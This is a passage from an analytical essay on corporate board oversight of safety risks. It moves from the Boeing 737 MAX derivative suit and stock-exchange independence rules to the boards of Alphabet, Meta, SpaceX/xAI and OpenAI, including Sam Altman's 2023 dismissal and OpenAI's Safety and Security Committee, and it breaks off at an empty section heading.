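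After the first crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, took a week to write to the board and told it the fleet was safe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had meanwhile estimated that the MAX would average a fatal crash every two to three years if Boeing did not change the software. Boeing reached the same conclusion in its own analysis, but managers did not brief the directors on the danger. Directors could choose whether to join the board's first call about the crash. In February 2019 they decided to delay their own investigation, and the second plane crashed weeks later. They created a committee for airplane safety that April.

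The shareholders also had the directors' emails. Days after the second crash, one director proposed a full meeting on quality, which Zurn read as evidence that the directors knew what had been missing. Another director, David Calhoun, told newspapers that the board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the plane, both of which were false according to the complaint. Boeing's stated aim for the interviews was to present the board as "an independent body that has exercised appropriate oversight".

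*Boeing* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) concluded that independent directors could be personally liable for failing to oversee a company's core risks. Independence neither helped Boeing's directors nor counted against them. They were free to question Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, but mostly accepted what he told them.

### What the settlement cost and changed

The directors settled for $237.5 million two months after Zurn's ruling, and Zurn approved the deal in February 2022. According to Carrier Management, insurers would pay the money to Boeing, minus up to $29.7 million for the shareholders' lawyers, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing had estimated its own costs from the crashes at more than $22 billion, so the settlement recovered about 1% of that. Zurn acknowledged that the dead and their families were the primary victims, but the families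 received nothing from the settlement because the lawsuit was about harm to the company.

Boeing also agreed to change its board. Lieff Cabraser, one of the firms that represented the shareholders, lists the terms in *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. Boeing had to separate the jobs of chairman and chief executive and have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. Its chief safety officer had to report to the board's safety committee. An ombudsperson would hear employees' concerns for five years.

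These changes addressed what had gone wrong, but they did not solve Boeing's safety problems. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. A better-informed board can ask about quality in the factory, but asking does not ensure that workers do the job properly.

An AI lab's directors could breach the same duty by never arranging to see the results of safety tests. A company that depends on one family of models resembles Blue Bell, where a single unsafe product threatened the whole business. The argument is harder to make about a company like Alphabet, which also sells advertising and cloud computing. Judges are more willing to fault a board for neglecting a legal requirement than for misjudging a business risk. California's SB 53 may therefore help shareholders, because it creates legal requirements for AI safety.

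The duty of oversight leaves the decision itself to the directors. If a board sees ambiguous test results, discusses them honestly and decides not to wait a month, it has probably met the duty, even if the model later causes great harm.

### What the exchanges mean by independent

In 2003, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require most American companies they list to have a majority of independent directors. Each board decides which of its own members are independent. On Nasdaq, where Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX trade, the board must conclude that a director has no relationship that would interfere with independent judgment. Some ties automatically prevent a director from counting as independent, such as having worked for the company in the past three years, or having been paid more than $120,000 by it in any 12 months of that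 period, not counting pay for board service.

The test for business partners is lenient. It disqualifies a supplier's executive only if the company's payments exceed 5% of the supplier's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more. Hock Tan, who joined Meta's board in 2024, runs the chipmaker Broadcom, which helps Meta design AI chips. Broadcom's revenue that year was about $52 billion, so under this test alone Meta could have paid it about $2.6 billion without disqualifying Tan. The board would still have had to consider whether the relationship affected his judgment.

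The exchanges also let independent directors own any amount of the company's stock, whereas a fund's independent directors cannot own any stock in its adviser. The exchanges worried that directors would be too friendly with managers to protect shareholders, and a director with a large holding has good reason to protect them. But that holding is a conflict of interest when the board must decide whether to delay a profitable model.

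A controlled company, in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, does not need a majority of independent directors or independent committees to set executives' pay and nominate directors. Every member of its audit committee must still be independent. Anthropic will be a controlled company too if it goes public as planned.

Founders often get this control by giving the shares they sell to the public fewer votes than their own, or none. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

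### Delaware's presumption

In March 2025 Delaware gave more weight to the stock exchanges' definition of independence. Judges must now presume that a listed company's director is disinterested in a transaction if the director is not a party to it and the board has found that the director meets the exchange's standard. If the transaction involves a controlling shareholder, the board must also have found the director independent of that shareholder. A plaintiff can rebut the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship.

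The new presumption would not have covered Rankin, because Blue Bell was not listed. But a retired executive of a listed company can pass the exchange's employment test three years after leaving. If the presumption extends to decisions about suing a colleague, which is not entirely clear, a shareholder challenging that director's independence would start at a disadvantage. A 28-year career under one family and a building named after the director might still be enough to overcome the presumption.

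The same law limited which company records shareholders can demand before they sue. They can still get minutes and other formal board materials, which were the basis of the Blue Bell case, but emails like those that helped the Boeing plaintiffs are now much harder to get. A shareholder who suspects that a board ignored safety will more often have to prove it from documents the company wrote for the record.

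### Evidence from ordinary companies

Bhagat and Black (2002), in *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, followed more than 900 large American companies and found that those with more independent boards did not perform better over the long run. Struggling companies tended to add independent directors, but the study found no sign that this helped.

Such studies are hard to interpret because, if struggling companies recruit outsiders, a simple comparison will make outsiders look bad even when they do some good. Research on fund boards has a similar problem, because low-fee advisers may be the ones that welcome independent directors.

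*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) estimated what happened when the law, rather than a company's own circumstances, changed its board. After the Enron scandal, new rules required every listed company to have a fully independent audit committee. Some companies already had one, while others had to add outsiders.

On average the added outsiders made little difference to performance, but it improved at companies that outsiders could easily learn about and got worse at companies where information was hard to get. The researchers judged this difficulty partly by how many stock analysts followed a company and how much their profit forecasts differed. A plausible explanation is that a board gains independence but loses knowledge when an outsider replaces an insider, and that it can easily regain the knowledge only at some companies.

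Information is probably hard for outsiders to get at frontier labs, because they can't easily see the results of internal tests. The finding is therefore a reason not to fill a lab's board with outsiders who have no staff or expertise of their own. The evidence is indirect, though, because the study measured profits and share values, and a board that rightly delayed a dangerous model could look worse by those measures.

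### Alphabet: two founders and a majority of outsiders

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's founders spent years seeking more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had asked for a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. The board above Google DeepMind is therefore the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

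Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, hold most of a class of Alphabet shares with ten votes each, which in 2025 gave them just over half of all shareholder votes. They were also directors, as was the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In its 2025 proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before they vote, Alphabet classified the other seven of its ten directors as independent by Nasdaq's standard. These seven could outvote the three insiders, but Page and Brin could together replace them at the next election.

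Google's rules leave the main safety decisions to people inside the company. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a warning threshold for a dangerous ability needs a response plan, which internal councils at Google and Google DeepMind review. The framework does not give any committee of Alphabet's board a vote on releasing the model. In 2024 the investment firm Trillium asked shareholders to add AI oversight to the charter of Alphabet's audit committee. Alphabet opposed the proposal, and it failed.

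### Meta: one founder and an order from a regulator

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, owned about 13% of the company and controlled about 60% of the votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). Meta is therefore a controlled company. Most of its directors have nonetheless come from outside the company, and its board has had an independent majority by Nasdaq's standard. But a director who wanted to block a model release that Zuckerberg supported would need his votes to be re-elected.

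Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, says the company will stop developing a model if it poses a critical risk that Meta cannot reduce. It leaves that judgment to "senior-level decision-makers" in management, not to a board committee.

Privacy is different because a regulator intervened. In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion over its handling of users' data and to create a privacy committee of independent directors. A separate independent committee chooses the members, and only a supermajority can remove them. The company must also review the privacy risks of every new product before launch and document its decisions. The order doesn't let the committee veto products, and it covers privacy, not the danger of a model helping someone build a weapon. But it shows that a regulator can protect a few directors from a founder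 who controls most of the votes.

### SpaceX: independent directors whom Musk can replace

Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. Musk already controlled both companies. xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had given up that status by May 2024. In its August 2025 safety framework, xAI said it intended to appoint "risk owners" within the company to deal with particular dangers.

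SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the public's Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class B holders elect a majority of the board by themselves. Musk has more than 82% of all the votes, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia’s Roelof Botha joins the SpaceX board, days after the record IPO*. His candidates would therefore win even if every other shareholder opposed them.

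In a letter described by Fortune (2026), critics of these arrangements pointed out that only Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, so he would have to vote against himself. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association that includes many pension funds, objected that the extra votes never expire, and CII (2026) argued that such structures entrench managers and reduce a company's long-run value. However, Lichtenberg cites research by finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market.

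Neither finding is about safety, which a founder's control could help or harm. A founder whom nobody can fire could hold back a dangerous model for a year despite shareholders' complaints. But if that founder wanted to release it, the other directors could not prevent it for long.

SpaceX's *S-1/A#2* lists eight directors at the time of the listing: Musk, the company's president, five people who run investment firms, and Donald Harrison, a senior executive at Google. Roelof Botha of the investment firm Sequoia joined days later as a ninth. At least four of the nine are independent by the company's account, but several have ties that might matter in a dispute with Musk:

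- Ira Ehrenpreis also sits on the board of Tesla, which Musk runs. Stockopedia's *Factbox* notes that SpaceX reviewed this tie before deciding that Ehrenpreis met Nasdaq's standard. Ehrenpreis was due to chair the committee on pay and nominations.
- Botha was once the finance chief of PayPal, which Musk co-founded. Fortune (2026) reported that Botha has no personal stake in SpaceX, though Sequoia is one of its key backers.
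- Harrison, whom the company counts as independent, works for a competitor. SpaceX names Google among its rivals in AI, so a delay to Grok could benefit Harrison's employer.

Antonio Gracias, a director since 2010, has a more direct conflict. Companies tied to his investment firm, Valor, have leased AI equipment to xAI in deals worth about $20.2 billion, according to KFGO. KFGO doesn't list him among the independent directors. Those companies have an interest in xAI being able to keep paying them, and xAI pays its bills partly by selling access to its models.

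The committees reported for SpaceX's new board deal with audits, pay and nominations, not whether a model is safe to release. SpaceX's shareholders would also find it harder to bring a case like Boeing's. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the stock before they can sue directors on the company's behalf, and SpaceX adopted the maximum. At the $1.75 trillion valuation that The American Bazaar reported before the listing, 3% is worth more than $50 billion. The two pension funds that led the Boeing case held about 0.2% of Boeing's shares.

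Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose changing company law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. This would fill the gap that the courts found at Blue Bell and Boeing, because someone on the board would be responsible for asking about safety. A committee alone would do less at SpaceX, where Musk could replace members who gave unwelcome answers. It would also need a protection like Meta's rule that only a supermajority can remove privacy committee members.

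## 2015 to 2023: OpenAI's first board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began with nearly the opposite arrangement to Meta and SpaceX, where outside directors keep their seats only as long as a founder wants them. A nonprofit with no shareholders controlled the company, and from 2019 its directors could not vote on certain questions if they had money at stake. In November 2023, four of the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later, he had his job back and three of the four had lost their seats.

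### The 2019 voting rule

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. By 2019 OpenAI's leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, so they set up a for-profit partnership, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investors' money.

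OpenAI capped what investors could earn (OpenAI, 2019). First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. Someone who put in $10 million could still make $1 billion, so investors had good reason to want successful products. But every investor and employee signed an agreement that the mission came first, even at the expense of their financial stake. Fan and Nguyen quote OpenAI's later explanation that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary" was humanity, not its investors. Unlike directors of an ordinary AI company, OpenAI's directors therefore did not owe their loyalty to people who gain from an early release.

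Under the voting rule, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time, and "only board members without such stakes can vote on decisions" where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the mission. OpenAI gave payouts to these two groups as an example.

OpenAI's rule closely resembles the separate vote that the 1970 Act gave a fund's non-interested directors on the adviser's contract. TechCrunch described the rule as letting only "non-interested members" vote, which is almost the phrase in the statute. The similarity may be a coincidence, since many boards ask members with a conflict of interest to recuse themselves.

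In some ways OpenAI's rule was stricter. Insiders can fill up to 60% of a fund's board and vote on the contract, although they can't approve it alone. At OpenAI, directors with stakes had to be a minority and could not vote on questions where investors' interests conflicted with the mission. The board had eight members in March 2019, so if three had held stakes, only the other five could have voted on those questions.

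OpenAI's test for a conflict was much narrower than fund law's, however. Fund law disqualifies the adviser's employees, their close relatives and some of their business partners, while OpenAI's rule counted only stakes in the partnership. Altman, the chief executive, held no shares directly and had only an indirect interest through an investment fund, so the rule might have let him vote on whether OpenAI should put its mission ahead of its investors.

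Fund directors also know what they must decide and when, because the adviser's contract comes up for renewal every year. OpenAI did not specify whether releasing a model counted as a conflict or who would decide. Its announcement included nothing like the section 15(c) duty to give directors the information they need. OpenAI made the rule itself, so no regulator enforced it.

### Six directors and a memo

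Three directors left in 2023, cutting the board from nine to six. Reid Hoffman, an investor, stepped down because of possible conflicts with his other investments. According to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Shivon Zilis, a technology executive close to Musk, resigned in March, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, resigned in July.

Three of the remaining six worked for OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. OpenAI called these three independent, and none of them held its shares.

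Fan and Nguyen question how independent these directors were. D'Angelo's company, Quora, was developing a chatbot platform, Poe, that arguably competed with OpenAI, though he disputed this. Fan and Nguyen also see a possible source of bias in Toner and McCauley's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and includes many people worried about AI. But the directors' job was to protect a mission, and believing in it hardly seems a reason to disqualify them. D'Angelo's business interest was closer to the kind of conflict that fund law is meant to catch.

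In October 2023 Toner published a paper that Sutskever remembered as criticizing OpenAI and praising its rival Anthropic. Sutskever later testified that he and Altman had discussed whether she should leave the board, and that he had at one point supported her leaving. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Altman then misled another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner removed.

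The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quotes, argued that Toner's departure from the six-member board would have given Altman a temporary majority, because he, Brockman and Sutskever would have outnumbered D'Angelo and McCauley by three to two. The three could then have filled the empty seats with allies. An adviser could not do this at most mutual funds, because the independent directors have nominated their own successors since the SEC's 2001 rules.

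Sutskever was already gathering evidence against Altman, and Reuters reported his testimony that he did so for about a year. At the independent directors' request, he put the evidence into a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it only to the three independent directors because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he learned of them.

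### November 16 to 22, 2023

On Thursday, November 16, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to trial exhibits described in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). The three independent directors were only half of the six-member board, so they needed Sutskever, an employee who held equity, for a majority.

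The board announced the decision on Friday. OpenAI (2023) stated that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job, but it gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman, who had not been at the meeting about Altman, resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft, which had agreed to invest about $13 billion, learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did.

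By Saturday investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return, and news outlets reported that the board was considering it. The talks failed on Sunday. The directors publicly defended their decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. Murati texted Altman through the night, telling him that the directors had explained their reasons to her and that they "don't care if everyone quits".

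On Monday, November 20, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at the company. Almost all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. The signatories told the directors that the board lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI. They also asked for two new lead independent directors and suggested Hurd and Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter.

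Counts of the letter's signatories differ, probably because people kept signing. Fan and Nguyen give nearly 670 of 700 employees, and Fortune (2023) gives more than 700 of roughly 750. Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, give 700 of 770. All three are above 90%. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

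Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return, and by Wednesday he and Brockman were back. Taylor became chairman of a new three-member board with Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only previous director to stay. Neither Altman nor Brockman got a seat at first. Laird (2023) reported in *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise* that Microsoft had a non-voting seat by the end of the month.

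### What the law firm found

On December 8, 2023, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but did not release the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024).

According to the summary, WilmerHale concluded that the old board's statement of November 17 had accurately described its reasons. It found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The directors had acted within their broad discretion, but they had moved quickly, without warning the main people affected, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee the upheaval.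 WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

That last finding is weaker than it may sound, because few dismissals are mandatory and a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts. The summary should also be read with caution, since it was released without the full report and the committee that hired WilmerHale belonged to a board that owed its existence to Altman's return. But the findings that the old board told the truth about its reasons and stayed within its powers were unfavorable to Altman.

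The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. It added three outside directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees. The hotline could give directors information that had not passed through the chief executive. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

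### What witnesses added in Musk v. Altman

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded the rival xAI, sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business for insiders. He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, and the removal of both men from their jobs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI replied that he was trying to damage a competitor.

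Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony. The nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The time limit for suing was three years (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

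The case therefore resolved no questions about the dismissal, but several of the people involved testified under oath. Toner had said in a 2024 interview that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She repeated this at the trial and added that it had not surprised her, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee him (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

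Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, testified that the entire board had been extremely concerned at not hearing about it beforehand. She was Musk's witness and has children with him, but on this point her account matches Toner's. Zilis was also worried about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had invested.

Other complaints concerned Altman's honesty. Field lists alleged lies or omissions about OpenAI's safety processes and Altman's ownership of its startup fund. Altman controlled that fund until 2024 but reportedly had no money in it. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Murati described him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says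 Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board reviewed models before release. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that no nonprofit board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and his testimony assumed that the allegations were true. Murati's testimony supports only part of the accusation. She had checked with Jason Kwon, another senior executive, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she then made sure that the model went through the review.

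The testimony complicates WilmerHale's finding that product safety was not the reason for the dismissal. Fried and Reiter, who argue that directors insulated from investors can defeat their own mission, describe the dismissal as apparently partly about safety. The two views can be reconciled, because the directors thought they could not rely on what Altman told them, and some of what he told them was about safety. A board in that position can't make a sound safety decision about any model, but nobody has shown that these directors thought a particular model was too dangerous to release.

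### Why the dismissal failed

Fan and Nguyen think the board lacked the power to enforce its decision. It had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it could not make anyone keep working for OpenAI, and Microsoft was ready to hire those who left. A fund that loses its adviser still has its stocks and bonds, whereas a lab that loses its researchers keeps its existing models but will struggle to build the next one. The 2019 rule could keep people with stakes in the company from voting but not from quitting, and many of those threatening to leave held stakes.

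Other testimony supports this. Zilis recalled that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described his company during the crisis as "below them, above them, around them". Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). However, nobody knows how many employees would have left, because the directors gave in before anyone had to act on the threat.

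There is also strong evidence, from people on different sides, that the directors handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale criticized the haste and the lack of an inquiry. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, testified that the board had not followed "a process that could be trusted" and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever said the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced.

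The directors' worst mistake was probably relying on Murati without securing her support. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that her conversations with the board had helped lead to the decision. Field reported that Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Employees knew only that the board had found Altman insufficiently candid, and the directors would not say about what.

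The directors kept their plan secret because warning Altman would have given him time to organize, and he organized very effectively once he knew. But they could have commissioned an investigation before dismissing him, as the fund directors in *Burks v. Lasker* did when they hired a retired chief judge. They could then have shown a respected outsider's findings to the staff and Microsoft.

An investigation would also have tested whether the board had good grounds for dismissing Altman. Sutskever had not checked several of Murati's claims with the people they concerned, and he admitted that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had been through the safety review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati described her concerns as "completely management related", and she wanted Altman back. WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not require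 removal also supports the view that the board lacked grounds.

Even so, this is the least convincing of the explanations. Toner, McCauley and Zilis knew without Sutskever's memo that nobody had told them about ChatGPT, and a board whose main task is oversight has reason to replace a chief executive it cannot believe. The board had the authority to dismiss Altman and good enough grounds for doing so, but those grounds were weaker than they should have been for a decision that could break up the company.

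It is harder to say whether the decision to dismiss Altman failed because the directors had too little power or because they handled it badly, since each problem made the other worse. With better preparation, the directors might have kept enough employees on their side for the decision to hold. But it would still have depended on acceptance by the staff, many of whom stood to gain financially from OpenAI's growth.

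## 2024 to 2026: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's directors used a board's most drastic power when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, and it failed. In 2024 the new board created a Safety and Security Committee, which can delay the release of a single model. Directors should find this power easier to use, because delaying one product for a few weeks threatens far fewer jobs and shares than dismissing the chief executive. They have used it, but OpenAI has published little about when or why.

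### From advice to authority

At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) announced in May that the committee would start with a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. Bret Taylor chaired it, and its other members from the board were Adam D'Angelo, Altman and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Five OpenAI employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Six of the nine members therefore worked for OpenAI, and Altman was helping to review decisions he was responsible for. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command, became a tenth member in June.

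After the review, the committee recommended independent oversight of safety, and the board agreed in September 2024. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on the committee, while Altman, Taylor and the employees left it. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) called the new committee independent and promised that managers would brief it on the safety tests of major models. The committee could delay a release over safety concerns "along with the full board". That wording left open whether it could act alone if other directors disagreed.

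### What the attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. A new public benefit corporation would run it, and the nonprofit would pay for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed California and Delaware not to object. In Delaware the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit. OpenAI's intended beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorney general therefore comes closest to representing the people a model might harm.

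OpenAI gave up the idea of separating the two organizations. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object to a version in which the nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions, and Delaware obtained very similar ones. Several of them affect safety decisions:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".
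- The committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- Within a year, at least one more nonprofit director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
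- A majority of the company's directors must be independent, and the company's board judges who is.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about how much that is, the nonprofit's board decides.

The law normally requires a public benefit corporation's directors to balance competing interests, but the mission-only rule goes further. In the earlier example, another month of testing costs the lab $1 billion in profit and saves the public $200 million on average. Directors balancing all the interests would probably release the model. OpenAI's directors must ignore the $1 billion and compare the $200 million with what the public loses by getting the model a month later. If that loss is only $50 million, they should wait.

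The rule doesn't always favor caution, because a useful model also benefits humanity. Directors could even argue that OpenAI needs the $1 billion to carry out its mission, which would make profit a factor in the decision again. The agreement doesn't expressly rule out that argument.

O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reported Kolter's view that the agreements largely confirm powers the committee already had. But OpenAI's nonprofit must now notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

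Kolter has some protection from investors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a two-thirds vote of the company's shareholders can remove its directors, though no more than a third of them in any 12-month period. Shareholders can't use that vote against Kolter because he is not a director of the company. But the agreement has no rule like Meta's, which allows only a supermajority to remove members of the privacy committee.

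The extent of the committee's powers is also unclear. The nonprofit's board defined them in a resolution dated September 15, 2024, and the 2025 agreement promised a contract that would give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor the contract. If the committee can only halt releases, OpenAI can release a model unless the directors act. If OpenAI needs the committee's approval, it must wait for them to act, much as a fund adviser's contract lapses unless the fund's independent directors approve it.

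### Who counts as independent

Under OpenAI's agreement, independent directors can't be employees or managers and must have no relationship that could compromise their judgment, "in the determination of the PBC Board" (the board of the company, a public benefit corporation). Unlike fund law and the stock exchanges' rules, the agreement automatically excludes no one else, and the directors judge one another's other relationships.

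Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026. The board could easily meet the independence requirement under a narrow definition, because Altman was then the only director who worked for the company. But the coalition counted six of the nonprofit's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, and judged the company "potentially noncompliant".

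Two of the six, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had arrived in July. Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank, and Vince runs the bank BNY. Both banks are OpenAI customers, large enough for the company to profile them on its website. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, saw the appointments as preparation for selling shares to the public. Taylor, who chairs both boards, said instead that the two had used technology to reshape financial services and that their experience would matter as OpenAI served more businesses.

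Fund law offers some support for treating the directors tied to Nubank and BNY as independent. An ordinary customer of an adviser's brokerage arm can normally still qualify as an independent director, and Nubank and BNY likewise pay OpenAI rather than receive money from it. A bank may want a better model early, but it also has a lot to lose if the model is insecure.

Other directors' ties are harder to dismiss. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's Quora is a major customer through its chatbot platform, Poe. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data center fund that stands to gain if AI companies need more computing. Altman's personal stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth over $2 billion, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026.

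D'Angelo's interests matter most here because he joined the safety committee at its start and stayed on when it became independent. *OpenAI Report Card* lists him, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as personal shareholders in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. OpenAI pays Cerebras, so the argument for excusing customers doesn't apply. The strength of the conflict depends on how much of Cerebras D'Angelo owns and whether he takes part in decisions that affect OpenAI's need for chips. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI had asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to look into the contract.

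The nonprofit also has money at stake. At the restructuring it received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement warned that this possible reward could bias the committee toward speed. No director would personally receive the money, and the mission-only rule forbids directors to consider it in a safety decision. But a director who believes in the nonprofit's charitable work might easily see a higher share price as good for the mission.

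### One group of people, two boards

When Not For Private Gain published its review, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, but the people on both boards would be deciding whether to remove themselves. The coalition had warned in 2025 that this power means little if those people are mainly loyal to the company.

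The overlap between the two boards can reasonably be defended, at least for safety decisions. The company's directors may consider only the mission when making those decisions, so people who serve on both boards owe the same duty in both roles. Committee members also know more about the company's plans than outsiders would, because they hear about them as company directors.

A director's roles on the two boards can conflict when deciding what counts as a safety decision. Whether a director sees a launch date as a commercial question or a safety question can depend on whether they have just seen the sales forecast or the test results. OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security" issues. The agreement requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each, which the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide.

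In May 2026 a coalition asked Bonta to assess whether this structure does enough to protect against conflicts of interest, according to a press release from the Economic Security Project. The coalition's main concern was the nonprofit's assets, whose value depends on the company that nearly all the nonprofit's directors also run.

### Two formal delays

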